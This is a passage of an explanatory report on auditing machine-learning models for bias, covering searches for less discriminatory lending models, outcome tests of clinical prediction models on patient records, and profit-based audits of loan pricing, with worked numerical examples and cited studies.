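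These variations can also make it possible to choose a less biased model without losing accuracy. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 400 in each group would repay. One model rejects everyone who would default, but also rejects 100 applicants who would repay, all from Group B. It is 90% accurate and approves 80% of Group A and 60% of Group B. A second model also rejects everyone who would default, but wrongly rejects 50 applicants from each group. It is also 90% accurate, and it approves 70% of each group.

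Models can be about equally accurate but differ in how they treat different groups, which researchers call model multiplicity. This undermines the common defence that a gap between groups is necessary for accuracy, and it gives an auditor a reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative. US lenders have faced less legal pressure to look for one since the CFPB's April 2026 rule, but the search methods work in any field.

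### Four ways to search

In the oldest method, the developer retrains the model without each feature in turn and looks for those that add a lot to the gap between groups but little to accuracy. This fails when two features carry the same information, because removing either one changes nothing while the other remains. Testing combinations solves that problem, but 30 features have about a billion combinations, so developers use optimisation software to pick which ones to try.

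A second method is to train many candidate models and keep the one with the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 models for each design, changing only the random seed or the sample of training records, and simulated a developer who picks the best of 100. On data about US incomes, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate on new data, with no significant loss of performance. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the gap shrank by about 1 point or less, but performance improved slightly. On a much smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already tiny, picking the best of 100 made no measurable difference.

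The third method is reweighting. Besides correcting a group's share of the data, weights can make the outcome equally frequent in every group. If two groups of equal size have default rates of 20% and 10%, each defaulter in the first gets a weight of 0.75 and each defaulter in the second a weight of 1.5. With corresponding weights for people who repaid, both groups appear to default 15% of the time. Alcarva raised the adverse impact ratio to 0.85 with reweighting, which lowered AUROC by 0.011. However, the model learns from data that no longer reflect the groups' true risks, so the auditor needs to recheck calibration.

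The fourth method adds a fairness penalty to what the training procedure minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ. Suppose three possible models have errors of 10.0, 10.2 and 11.0 and gaps of 8, 5 and 1. The first has the lowest total of error plus λ times the gap when λ is 0, the second when λ is 0.1, and the third when λ is 0.5. Adversarial debiasing is a related method in which a second model detects disparities in the first model's output and feeds them back into training.

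The last two methods use people's group membership during training, although the finished model doesn't need it. The method that generates random candidate models uses group membership only to choose between them. This difference may matter legally. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) notes that the risk of reverse-discrimination lawsuits discourages employers from looking for alternatives at all.

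### How far a search can go

Critics object that these searches could go on forever, because the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for stopping. The expected benefit of training one more model is the probability that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The developer stops when this benefit falls below the smallest reduction in the gap that would justify the cost of training another model.

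Nobody knows the probability exactly, but Hays and colleagues prove an upper limit for it. After t models, with a chance α that the limit ever fails, it is:

1 − ((t − 1) ÷ α + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

With α at 5%, the limit after 100 models is 7.4%. If the smallest gap so far is 5 percentage points, the next model can't reduce it by more than 5, so the expected gain in the worst case is at most 0.37 points after 100 models and 0.05 points after 1,000. In tests on public data sets, including US mortgage applications, the actual gain per extra model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than 10. The rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a developer who stops at 60 may still find a better model by changing the features.

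Laufer and colleagues asked what is possible in theory. In the earlier example with two groups of 1,000 people, a perfectly accurate model would flag 200 people in one group and 100 in the other, because their base rates differ. To equalise the flag rates with the fewest false positives, a developer would flag another 100 people in the second group. That produces a false positive rate of 100 ÷ 1,700, or 5.9%. If performance is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, it falls from 1 to 0.94. An alternative with no gap in flag rates and at least equal performance therefore exists for any model that scores 0.94 or less, including the one in the earlier example, which scored only 0.70.

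This proves that these particular people could be sorted the way the rival sorts them, but not that anyone could build the rival from the available features. Unless a model is far more accurate than most real ones, the result rules out the argument that base rates make a gap mathematically unavoidable.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. This gives companies only a limited excuse, because they also show that an efficient method can get as close to the best answer as the developer likes, at least if the developer has full information about the population. A rule that requires only alternatives with a meaningfully smaller gap avoids most of the difficulty.

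In practice, searches for less discriminatory models rely on samples, and lenders see repayment only for the loans they granted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test that uses such limited data to assess whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group, which excludes models that keep their overall accuracy by becoming less accurate for one group.

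### Searching from outside the company

People who sue a company for disparate impact seldom have the data or computing power to build an alternative model. Cen and colleagues propose that these plaintiffs train small models to estimate what a large one could achieve.

The claimant trains small models with different fairness penalties and plots each one's prediction error against its gap. The best models form a curve, called a Pareto frontier, that shows the lowest error achieved at each gap. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for this curve with seven constants. In their theory, a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The claimant can therefore fit the constants using small models, enter the sizes of the company's model and training data, and see how far the company's model lies from the frontier. If it lies well above the curve, a model with the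 same error and a smaller gap should exist. The company would have to supply those two sizes, some test data and a small sample of its training data, but not the model.

In principle, seven small models are enough to fit the formula, one for each constant, but that leaves no results to check the fit against. The researchers used 100 penalty settings with three runs each. They tested the formula only on synthetic data, varying the size of the model but not the amount of data. The curves matched well, but several sets of constants fitted the same results, so extrapolating to a much larger model is risky. The theory also assumes that group membership shifts the outcome in a simple way, and it lets the model use group membership as an input, which a US lender's model can't do. For now, such an estimate is better suited to persuading a court to order access to the real model than to proving that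 an alternative exists.

### The Upstart monitorship

Even with full access, two sides can disagree about what counts as an alternative. Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to assess and price consumer loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data raised prices for people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students. Upstart disputed this, but made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax monitor its model and publish the results.

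Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for starting a search for alternative models. The monitor then tried many combinations of features and training settings. The report concentrates on two of the resulting models, both with smaller approval gaps for Black applicants. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, where lower is better.

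| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90. Whether either was a viable alternative depended on how much extra error was acceptable.

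Upstart tests a model by dividing its data into parts, training on all but one and measuring the error on the part left out, then repeating this for each part. The results for its own model varied enough that the average error on new data would fall within 10 points of the reported figure only about 68% of the time. The monitor argued that Upstart accepts this uncertainty whenever it deploys a model, so it should also accept an alternative whose average error is up to 10 points higher, a standard that Model 2 met but Model 4 did not.

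Upstart compared the two models on the same parts of the data. Suppose its current model has errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on five parts, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The difference is small next to the variation between parts, but the alternative is worse every time. Upstart's method is the better way to detect a difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business, which the monitor wanted to know.

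The evidence on that was mixed. In a separate experiment, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. But the monitor had used later data to decide which features to remove, which may have helped the alternative. Model 2 predicted default as accurately as Upstart's model did, and was less accurate only when early repayment was also counted. However, a 3.6% fall in profit is a real cost for investors, although the estimate assumes that Upstart's existing predictions are exactly right.

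Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. The company adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not its standard for acceptable accuracy, and the monitorship ended in 2024 without agreement. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* records Upstart's claim, which the monitor didn't check, that its own approach could substantially reduce approval disparities. Upstart planned to use its new technique, adversarial debiasing, mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80.

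Relman Colfax warned that if a fairer alternative must match the existing model's accuracy exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one. The existing model was built to do as well as possible on the chosen accuracy measure, so almost any change makes it less accurate by that measure. A lender can avoid much of the dispute over how much accuracy to give up by setting the acceptable loss before it searches for alternatives, using its own rules for other decisions. For example, some lenders keep using a model until its accuracy has dropped by 5%, so they would struggle to argue that a 1% drop rules out a fairer model.

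### When the gap returns in use

A developer who picks the smallest of many measured gaps is partly picking a lucky measurement. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 5 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest measured gap will be about 2.5 points, but that model's gap will still be 5 points when the lender uses it. The effect is usually smaller than this because measurements on the same test data share some of their error. It grows with the number of models compared and shrinks with the size of the test set.

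In simulated searches by Laufer and colleagues on US income data, the model with the smallest gap on the selection data also had the smallest gap on new data between 30% and 73% of the time. On the small German data set, this happened less than 2% of the time, little better than choosing at random. They therefore argue against punishing companies for having rejected a model that later turns out to be fairer, because even an honest search will often reject such a model.

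A dishonest search can shrink the reported gap much further. Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that approves everyone in the training data who repaid and everyone who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the training data and has no gap among the later applicants, but it is useless for deciding whom to approve. A very flexible model can do something similar less obviously. Other researchers call it "D-hacking" when companies exploit this to report a smaller gap than applicants will experience.

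One way to guard against this is to keep a third set of records that nobody uses for training or for choosing between models, preferably from a later period, and to report the gap on that set with its margin of error. Even this test won't show how the gap will change if different people apply. If a lender's new advertising reaches fewer low-income people from one group, the approval gap may shrink even though the model hasn't changed, and it may widen again when the advertising changes. The lender should therefore recalculate approval rates by group every few months. It can do this without waiting to see who repays, so it can spot a returning gap long before it knows whether the new model's predictions were accurate.

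## Testing a clinical prediction model on patient records

Inspecting a clinical model's data and design can suggest where it might be biased, but not how often it is wrong about a particular hospital's patients. An auditor measures that by running an outcome test on the hospital's records.

### The procedure

Take a model that predicts which inpatients will develop an infection. The auditor would test it like this:

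1. Collect recent local records of everyone the model would have scored, leaving out any patients its developers trained it on. Use only scores from before a doctor diagnosed or treated the infection. A model that reacts to an order for antibiotics isn't predicting anything.
2. Fix the threshold at the value staff use in care. A gap at some other threshold may not affect anyone.
3. Calculate the true positive and false positive rates for each group, with a confidence interval around each gap.
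4. Compare predicted with observed risk in each group.
5. Read the records of patients the model missed.
6. Repeat the test after deployment.

Suppose the model flags 328 of 400 infected patients in Group A (82%) and 70 of 100 in Group B (70%). The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22. The model probably misses a higher share of infections in Group B, but the difference could be small or large.

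Checking calibration helps explain such a gap. If, among patients with scores between 10% and 20%, 15% of Group A and 24% of Group B turn out to be infected, the scores are too low for Group B and the developer needs to correct them. If the figure is 15% in both groups, and the other score bands match too, the scores are sound on average. Infected patients in Group B may still get low scores because their records contain less information, in which case the hospital would need better inputs or a lower threshold for everyone.

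Reading the missed cases can show what is lacking. If 20 of the 30 missed patients in Group B had no blood count in their first 12 hours, late testing is a likely cause. The auditor should also read Group A's missed cases to check whether late testing is just as common there. This work is much easier if the hospital logs the model version, inputs and output for every decision, as *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

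### From chest X-rays to hospital risk scores

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known audit of this kind. The team trained models on three public collections totalling about 700,000 chest X-rays, then counted how often a model labelled a patient with disease as having "no finding". This error could make a sick patient wait longer to be seen. It was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. The error rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

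In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) questioned what had caused the gaps. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the labels could be wrong more often for some groups. The groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was. The models may well have underdiagnosed these patients, but error rates alone couldn't show why.

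Later work has turned to foundation models, which learn from very large collections and can do many tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) audited one that had learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, testing it on five data sets from several countries and comparing it with board-certified radiologists. The model missed disease in marginalised groups more often than the radiologists did. It did particularly badly for Black women, missing about half of those affected for some findings, including an enlarged heart. The comparison with radiologists makes it harder to attribute the gap to some patients' images being difficult for anyone to read.

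Alu and colleagues tested whether their audit could detect a bias they had planted. They generated 1,000 synthetic patients, among whom men were less likely than equally sick women to return to hospital within 30 days, and trained two models to predict readmission. The gap in true positive rates between the sexes was 25.6 percentage points for a logistic regression (p = 0.008) and 5.5 points for a random forest (p = 0.57). Alu and colleagues conclude that their audit can tell systematic discrimination from chance.

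The random forest's result doesn't show that the model was fair. The researchers' formula for readmission implies roughly 150 to 180 readmitted patients of each sex, too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 15 points. The measured gap was also a poor guide to the strength of the planted bias. When they made the bias eight times stronger, the logistic regression's gap rose only from 15.8 to 29.8 points.

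In the simulated data, men returned less often, so a model that gave them lower scores matched the records. In a real hospital, the same pattern could mean that the men were healthier in some unrecorded way or that doctors were less willing to readmit them, and the records wouldn't show which.

### Disease that nobody diagnosed

The main limit of testing on patient records is that the records can have the same bias as the model. For example, if two groups each have 100 sick patients, and doctors diagnose 90 in Group A but only 60 in Group B, the records show the other 10 in Group A and 40 in Group B as healthy.

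| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
| Diagnosed and flagged by the model | 81 | 54 |
| Undiagnosed and flagged by the model | 2 | 10 |
| Measured true positive rate | 81 ÷ 90 = 90% | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% |
| Actual true positive rate | 83 ÷ 100 = 83% | 64 ÷ 100 = 64% |

The model misses 17 sick patients in Group A and 36 in Group B, but the auditor finds no bias because they see a true positive rate of 90% in both groups. This can easily happen when a model learns from past diagnoses, because it becomes good at recognising the kind of patient doctors already diagnose. More records of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

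The false positive rate is wrong too, because the 10 undiagnosed patients in Group B whom the model correctly flagged count as false alarms. Retraining the model to remove these "errors" will make it worse at finding patients whom doctors overlooked.

### Finding the missing cases

The most direct remedy is to have clinicians examine some of the undiagnosed patients, including some the model didn't flag, without seeing the model's score or the original diagnosis. Suppose Group B has 1,000 patients, and the model also flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. That leaves 100 undiagnosed patients with a flag and 840 without. The hospital could examine all 100 and a random third (280) of the 840.

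If the reviewers find 10 sick patients among the 100 and another 10 among the 280, the second 10 represent 30 in the full group. The estimated number of sick patients is then 60 + 10 + 30, or 100. The model flagged 64 of them, which matches the actual rate of 64%. If the hospital had examined only the flagged patients, it would have counted 70 sick people and put the rate at 91%.

Such estimates are imprecise because they rest on a few cases. If the reviewers had happened to find 6 sick people among the 280, the estimate would have been 73%. A second radiologist can reread an old scan, but if a patient never had a scan, rereading their notes may reveal nothing, so some patients will need a new test.

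Another remedy is to use an outcome that doesn't depend on who got tested. A blood test that every patient has on admission is better than a diagnosis that only some doctors look for. Death is hard to miss, but it has many causes and depends partly on treatment. Emergency admission is a weaker choice because it depends partly on whether someone can reach a hospital.

Follow-up can reveal missed cases of diseases that eventually become apparent. If a model finds no cancer on a scan and the patient is diagnosed a year later, a radiologist can check whether the tumour was already visible. But patients who move away or lose their insurance drop out of the records and look healthy. The auditor should therefore report what share of each group was still in contact with the hospital when follow-up ended.

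Follow-up is harder once staff start using the model, because their response to an alert can change the outcome. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents an infection, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. The hospital can avoid this by first recording the model's scores for a few months without showing them to anyone.

### Differences that may be medically justified

A gap in error rates can arise because some forms of a disease are more common in one group than in another. Suppose a model detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones in both groups. If 80% of the cases in Group A and 40% of those in Group B are severe, the model's true positive rate is 82% for Group A and 66% for Group B. Comparing patients with equally severe disease would remove this 16-point gap.

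That explains the gap but doesn't necessarily justify it. Group A may have more severe cases because its members get to a doctor late, in which case the model's better figure for them is a sign of worse care. And if mild cases benefit most from treatment, missing them harms Group B more, whatever causes the gap. An auditor should report the gap with and without the adjustment, and ask clinicians whether the factor behind the gap should affect who gets care.

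### Race in clinical equations

Some clinical formulas use race as an input. The best-known dispute is over estimates of kidney function, which doctors usually calculate from creatinine in the blood. A 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. In the United States, adults generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate is 20 or lower. The multiplier raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9, so a Black patient could miss the threshold when a non-Black patient with otherwise identical inputs met it.

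Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single multiplier treats everyone in a racial category as alike. Defenders replied that dropping the multiplier would make the estimates less accurate for Black patients. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) tested this claim by comparing estimates with directly measured kidney function. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

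| Equation using creatinine | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Both sides therefore had evidence. The 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, but deleting the multiplier led to a larger underestimate. US kidney specialists recommended the refitted equation, which spreads the error across both groups, even though it leaves a bigger difference in error between them than the 2009 equation did. An estimate that is too low can bring earlier referral and a place on the transplant list, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug or prescribe too little of it, so neither direction of error is safe for every decision. Adding cystatin C, another blood marker, is a better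 solution because it made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between groups.

Including race in a model can sometimes help the group that critics worry about. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) found that a recorded family history of colorectal cancer predicted the disease less well for Black people than for White people, as one would expect if Black families' histories were less complete. A model that included race placed more Black participants in its high-risk group, which would give them better access to screening.

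Cross and colleagues suggest replacing race with measures of socioeconomic deprivation, which can be estimated from a postcode. Deprivation may be closer to the real cause of a difference in risk, but a postcode can also act as a proxy for race. An auditor should run the model with and without race on the same patients, compare both sets of predictions with the best available measurement, and count how many patients in each group would get a different decision.

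### New hospitals and later years

A model that performs well where it was developed can fail elsewhere. Cross and colleagues cite a sepsis model from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, as an example of a model used on patients who differ from those in its training data. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

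A model's performance can also change over time within one hospital, which is known as drift. A new laboratory machine, a change in how staff code diagnoses, or a new clinic nearby can cause drift. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, a 2026 opinion article in The Regulatory Review, warns that clinical AI may fail quietly over months.

Drift in one small group barely changes the overall figures, so the hospital has to monitor each group separately. But a small group may have only five infections a month, too few to judge the model's performance monthly. A sensible compromise is to check overall calibration and flag rates every month, review each group's errors over a rolling year, and run a full test after any change to the software, threshold or laboratory equipment. The hospital should decide beforehand how large a drop in performance would make it switch the model off.

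### What clinicians do with the score

Patients benefit from a flag only if someone acts on it. Cross and colleagues list as a risk of deployment that doctors may follow the AI's recommendations for some patients and override them for others. Suppose a model flags 80% of infected patients in each of two groups, so a test of the model alone would find no gap. If staff act on 90% of the flags in Group A and 60% of those in Group B, then 72% of infected patients in Group A get early treatment because of the model, compared with 48% in Group B.

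To detect this, the hospital has to record whether staff responded to each flag, how quickly, and why they dismissed it if they did. A nurse who dismisses flags because she knows the scores run too high for some patients may be correcting the model's mistakes. The auditor can check by comparing how often dismissed flags turned out to be right in each group. If 5% were right in Group A and 20% in Group B, staff are too ready to dismiss flags for Group B.

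### How many US hospitals test for bias

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. ONC, the federal health IT office that funds it, published these results for hospitals that use predictive AI:

| Share of hospitals that tested for bias on local data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most of their models | 44% | 57% |
| Some or a few of their models | 29% | 17% |
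| Any of their models | 73% | 74% |

The share of hospitals doing any testing barely changed, but those that did tested more of their models. In 2024 another 21% answered "don't know", so only about 5% said they tested none.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, got a slightly lower figure from the same 2024 survey because they also counted hospitals whose models were not built into the health record system. They found that 52.9% of hospitals with predictive models tested most or all of them for bias. About a third did not consistently test their models for accuracy, test them for bias or monitor them after deployment. By either calculation, roughly 40% of all US hospitals used predictive models and tested most of them for bias.

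The survey for 2025 asked about bias again, but no published figure extends the trend. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, reported that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, but not how many tested either for bias. Their 69% isn't comparable with ONC's 71% for 2024 because it includes AI outside the health record system and counts "don't know" as not using AI, whereas ONC left those answers out.

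The questions have also changed, and the one on monitoring after deployment was new in 2024. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has separate questions about bias in predictive models (for example, whether false positive rates are equal across races or conditions) and bias in generative AI (for example, whether text is less useful for some groups). The American Hospital Association (2026) kept both questions in its next survey, so a consistent series may be possible from 2025 onwards.

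All these figures probably overstate how thoroughly hospitals test their models. Only about half of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024, and the researchers could adjust for a hospital's size and type but not for its attitude to testing. The chief information officer usually answers for the hospital. A hospital can say yes after comparing one error rate between two groups, and nobody asks what it found or whether it had enough cases for a reliable comparison.

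Hospitals also seem to do the least testing on models that especially need it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023 hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test locally than hospitals using models for outpatient follow-up or billing. Yet the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues found to be biased chose patients for extra care outside the hospital. ONC found less testing at small, rural and independent hospitals, which also have fewer patients to test on.

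### What US rules require

No general federal rule requires a hospital to run the test described here. The closest is a 2024 Department of Health and Human Services regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in federally funded health care. From 1 May 2025, the regulation required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Because the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, an algorithm that predicts cost without using race may not be covered, although the regulation's general ban on discriminating through such tools would still apply. The department can amend the regulation, so a hospital should check the current text.

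Since January 2025, a separate rule has required developers of federally certified health record software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "model cards" cover the tool's training data, intended patients, known risks and performance. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

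ONC abolished both duties in a rule it finalised on 26 October 2026. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back its original plan. It removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but still dropped the model card requirement.

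ONC argued that the criteria it was cutting covered features already common in the market, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation. The Regulatory Review's article had called the model card the country's only mandatory minimum for transparency, and proposed making it a machine-readable record that hospitals could check continuously. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) also wrote to ONC to urge transparency. A model card cannot replace local testing, because the developer's figures come from other hospitals' patients. But 80% of hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from their health record supplier, and without the card they may not know which patients' records the model was trained on or whether anyone compared its errors between groups.

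The remaining disclosures are mostly voluntary. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates some AI tools as medical devices, has guidance encouraging developers to disclose known biases and gaps in their data, according to Alu and colleagues. A hospital's contract with the supplier can also require the old disclosures and give the hospital the right to export every score, so that it can run the test itself.

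## Testing a lending model on loan records

Lenders don't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, so an auditor can't calculate a lending model's error rates as they would for a clinical model. Auditors instead compare groups' approval rates (with or without adjusting for risk), default rates, or the profit on their loans.

### Approval rates

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from Group A and 45% of those from Group B. The adverse impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. An auditor needs only about 175 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large.

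However, the ratio doesn't show why the lender turned people down. The lender in this table approves 75% of low-risk applicants and 25% of high-risk ones, whatever their group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk applicants | 700 | 400 |
| Low-risk approvals (75%) | 525 | 300 |
| High-risk applicants | 300 | 600 |
| High-risk approvals (25%) | 75 | 150 |
| Overall approval rate | 60% | 45% |

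If the risk ratings are right, the whole gap comes from the larger share of high-risk applicants in Group B. Auditors also compare average interest rates, which have the same problem because riskier borrowers pay more.

### Approval rates adjusted for risk

Comparing people with the same risk removes the gap in this example. When there are many features, auditors usually use a regression, which estimates how the chance of approval changes with each feature, such as income, debts, credit history or group membership, when the others stay the same. The estimate for group membership is the approval gap between applicants who otherwise look alike in the auditor's data.

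Applicants who look alike in the auditor's data may look different to the lender. Suppose the lender also considers savings, which the auditor's data don't include. Among applicants with the same income and credit score, it approves 90% of those with savings and 50% of those without. If 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B have savings, the lender approves 74% of Group A and 66% of Group B. The auditor sees an 8-point gap and may wrongly conclude that the lender discriminates.

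An omitted variable can also hide discrimination. Suppose the lender approves 90% of Group A applicants with savings and 50% of those without, but only 80% and 40% in Group B. If 40% of Group A and 65% of Group B have savings, the lender approves 66% of each group, and an auditor who leaves out savings finds no gap.

Online lenders may use thousands of features, so an outside auditor will almost certainly be missing some. Coots and colleagues point out that an auditor who has every feature can also miss bias. A fully automated model that doesn't use race gives the same answer to any two people with identical features, so a regression that adjusts for every feature will find that race has no effect, however unfair the features are. For example, if a lender penalises everyone from colleges with many Black students, adjusting for college removes the racial gap from the results.

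### Default rates

An auditor can avoid having to choose what to adjust for by looking at whether borrowers repaid their loans. If a lender holds Group B to a stricter standard, the borrowers it approves from Group B should default less often than those it approves from Group A.

The trouble is that default rates can differ even when the standard is the same. Suppose a lender predicts everyone's risk perfectly and approves anyone below 10%. It lends to 1,000 people in each group:

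| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a 2% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Borrowers with an 8% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Expected defaults | 10 + 40 = 50 | 4 + 64 = 68 |
| Default rate | 5.0% | 6.8% |

The lender used one cutoff for everyone, but an auditor might conclude from default rates that it was more lenient with Group B. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. It arises because a default rate averages all approved borrowers, including those far from the cutoff, even though the cutoff affects the people close to it.

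Equal default rates can be misleading too. Suppose Group B's applicants all have a default risk of either 5% or 8%, and the lender rejects those at 8% while approving people in Group A with the same risk. If Group A's borrowers also default 5% of the time on average, the two groups' default rates are equal even though the lender is treating Group B worse.

### Profits

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing a lender's profits across groups of borrowers. A lender that prices loans accurately charges riskier borrowers just enough extra interest to cover their additional defaults, so its average return should be about the same for every group, even if their risks differ. If loans to one group earn more, the lender is probably charging that group too much for its risk.

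The table shows one-year loans from a lender that aims to earn 8%. For simplicity, borrowers who default repay nothing.

| Actual risk | Risk the lender predicts | Interest rate | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 13.7% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 10% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

In the first two rows, the default rates differ but the returns are equal because the lender estimated both risks correctly. In the last two rows, the return shows whether the lender overestimated or underestimated the risk.

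Real borrowers repay monthly, and some repay early, so auditors use the internal rate of return. This is the yearly rate r that satisfies:

amount lent = sum over all months t of repayment in month t ÷ (1 + r)^(t ÷ 12)

The auditor needs only each borrower's group and the payments on each loan. The test is practical for a regulator because it doesn't require seeing the model or its features.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

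Coots and colleagues ran this test on 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. The platform approved and priced loans automatically, without using race or sex. For the audit, it estimated race with BISG and sex from first names. The researchers added up the payments from each group's loans and calculated one return per group.

| Borrowers | Average yearly cost of the loan (APR) | Default rate | Lender's return |
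|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more than White borrowers, but the higher price didn't fully cover their higher rate of default, so the platform seems to have undercharged them. An auditor who looked only at prices might think it had overcharged them. Hispanic borrowers paid about the same as Black borrowers but defaulted less, and the platform earned its usual return on them.

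Women paid almost the same price as men, although they defaulted less often. Comparing prices alone would not have revealed a problem, but the profit test indicates that women paid too much for their risk. The excess was small for each borrower. On the average woman's loan of about $9,400, a difference of 0.8 points in the lender's return is worth at most $75 a year, and less as she pays off the debt.

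### Why the returns differed

Differences in risk can also cause a gap in returns, even without mispricing. Many lenders want a higher return on riskier loans to compensate for the uncertainty, and this platform's target return rose with the share of the loan it expected to lose. Risk would explain the lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men if those groups were safer, but they were among the groups with the highest target returns and the largest losses. Without mispricing, their loans should have earned slightly more than others.

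Another possibility was that men and Black borrowers shopped around more and accepted only good offers. Shopping could matter a lot, because only about 15% of approved applicants in a later set of 125,345 applications took the loan. To test this, Coots and colleagues estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. The gaps between groups had the same pattern. These estimates are weaker evidence than the actual returns, because the researchers had to extrapolate from people who borrowed to people who turned the loan down.

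That left errors in the predicted risks. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same features, again without race or sex. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's.

The platform's own score could have had different errors, but its interest rates suggest that it had the same ones. If a score is calibrated, people who pay the same interest rate should default equally often. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. Outside auditors can use this check too, since interest rates and defaults are usually easier to obtain than a lender's scores.

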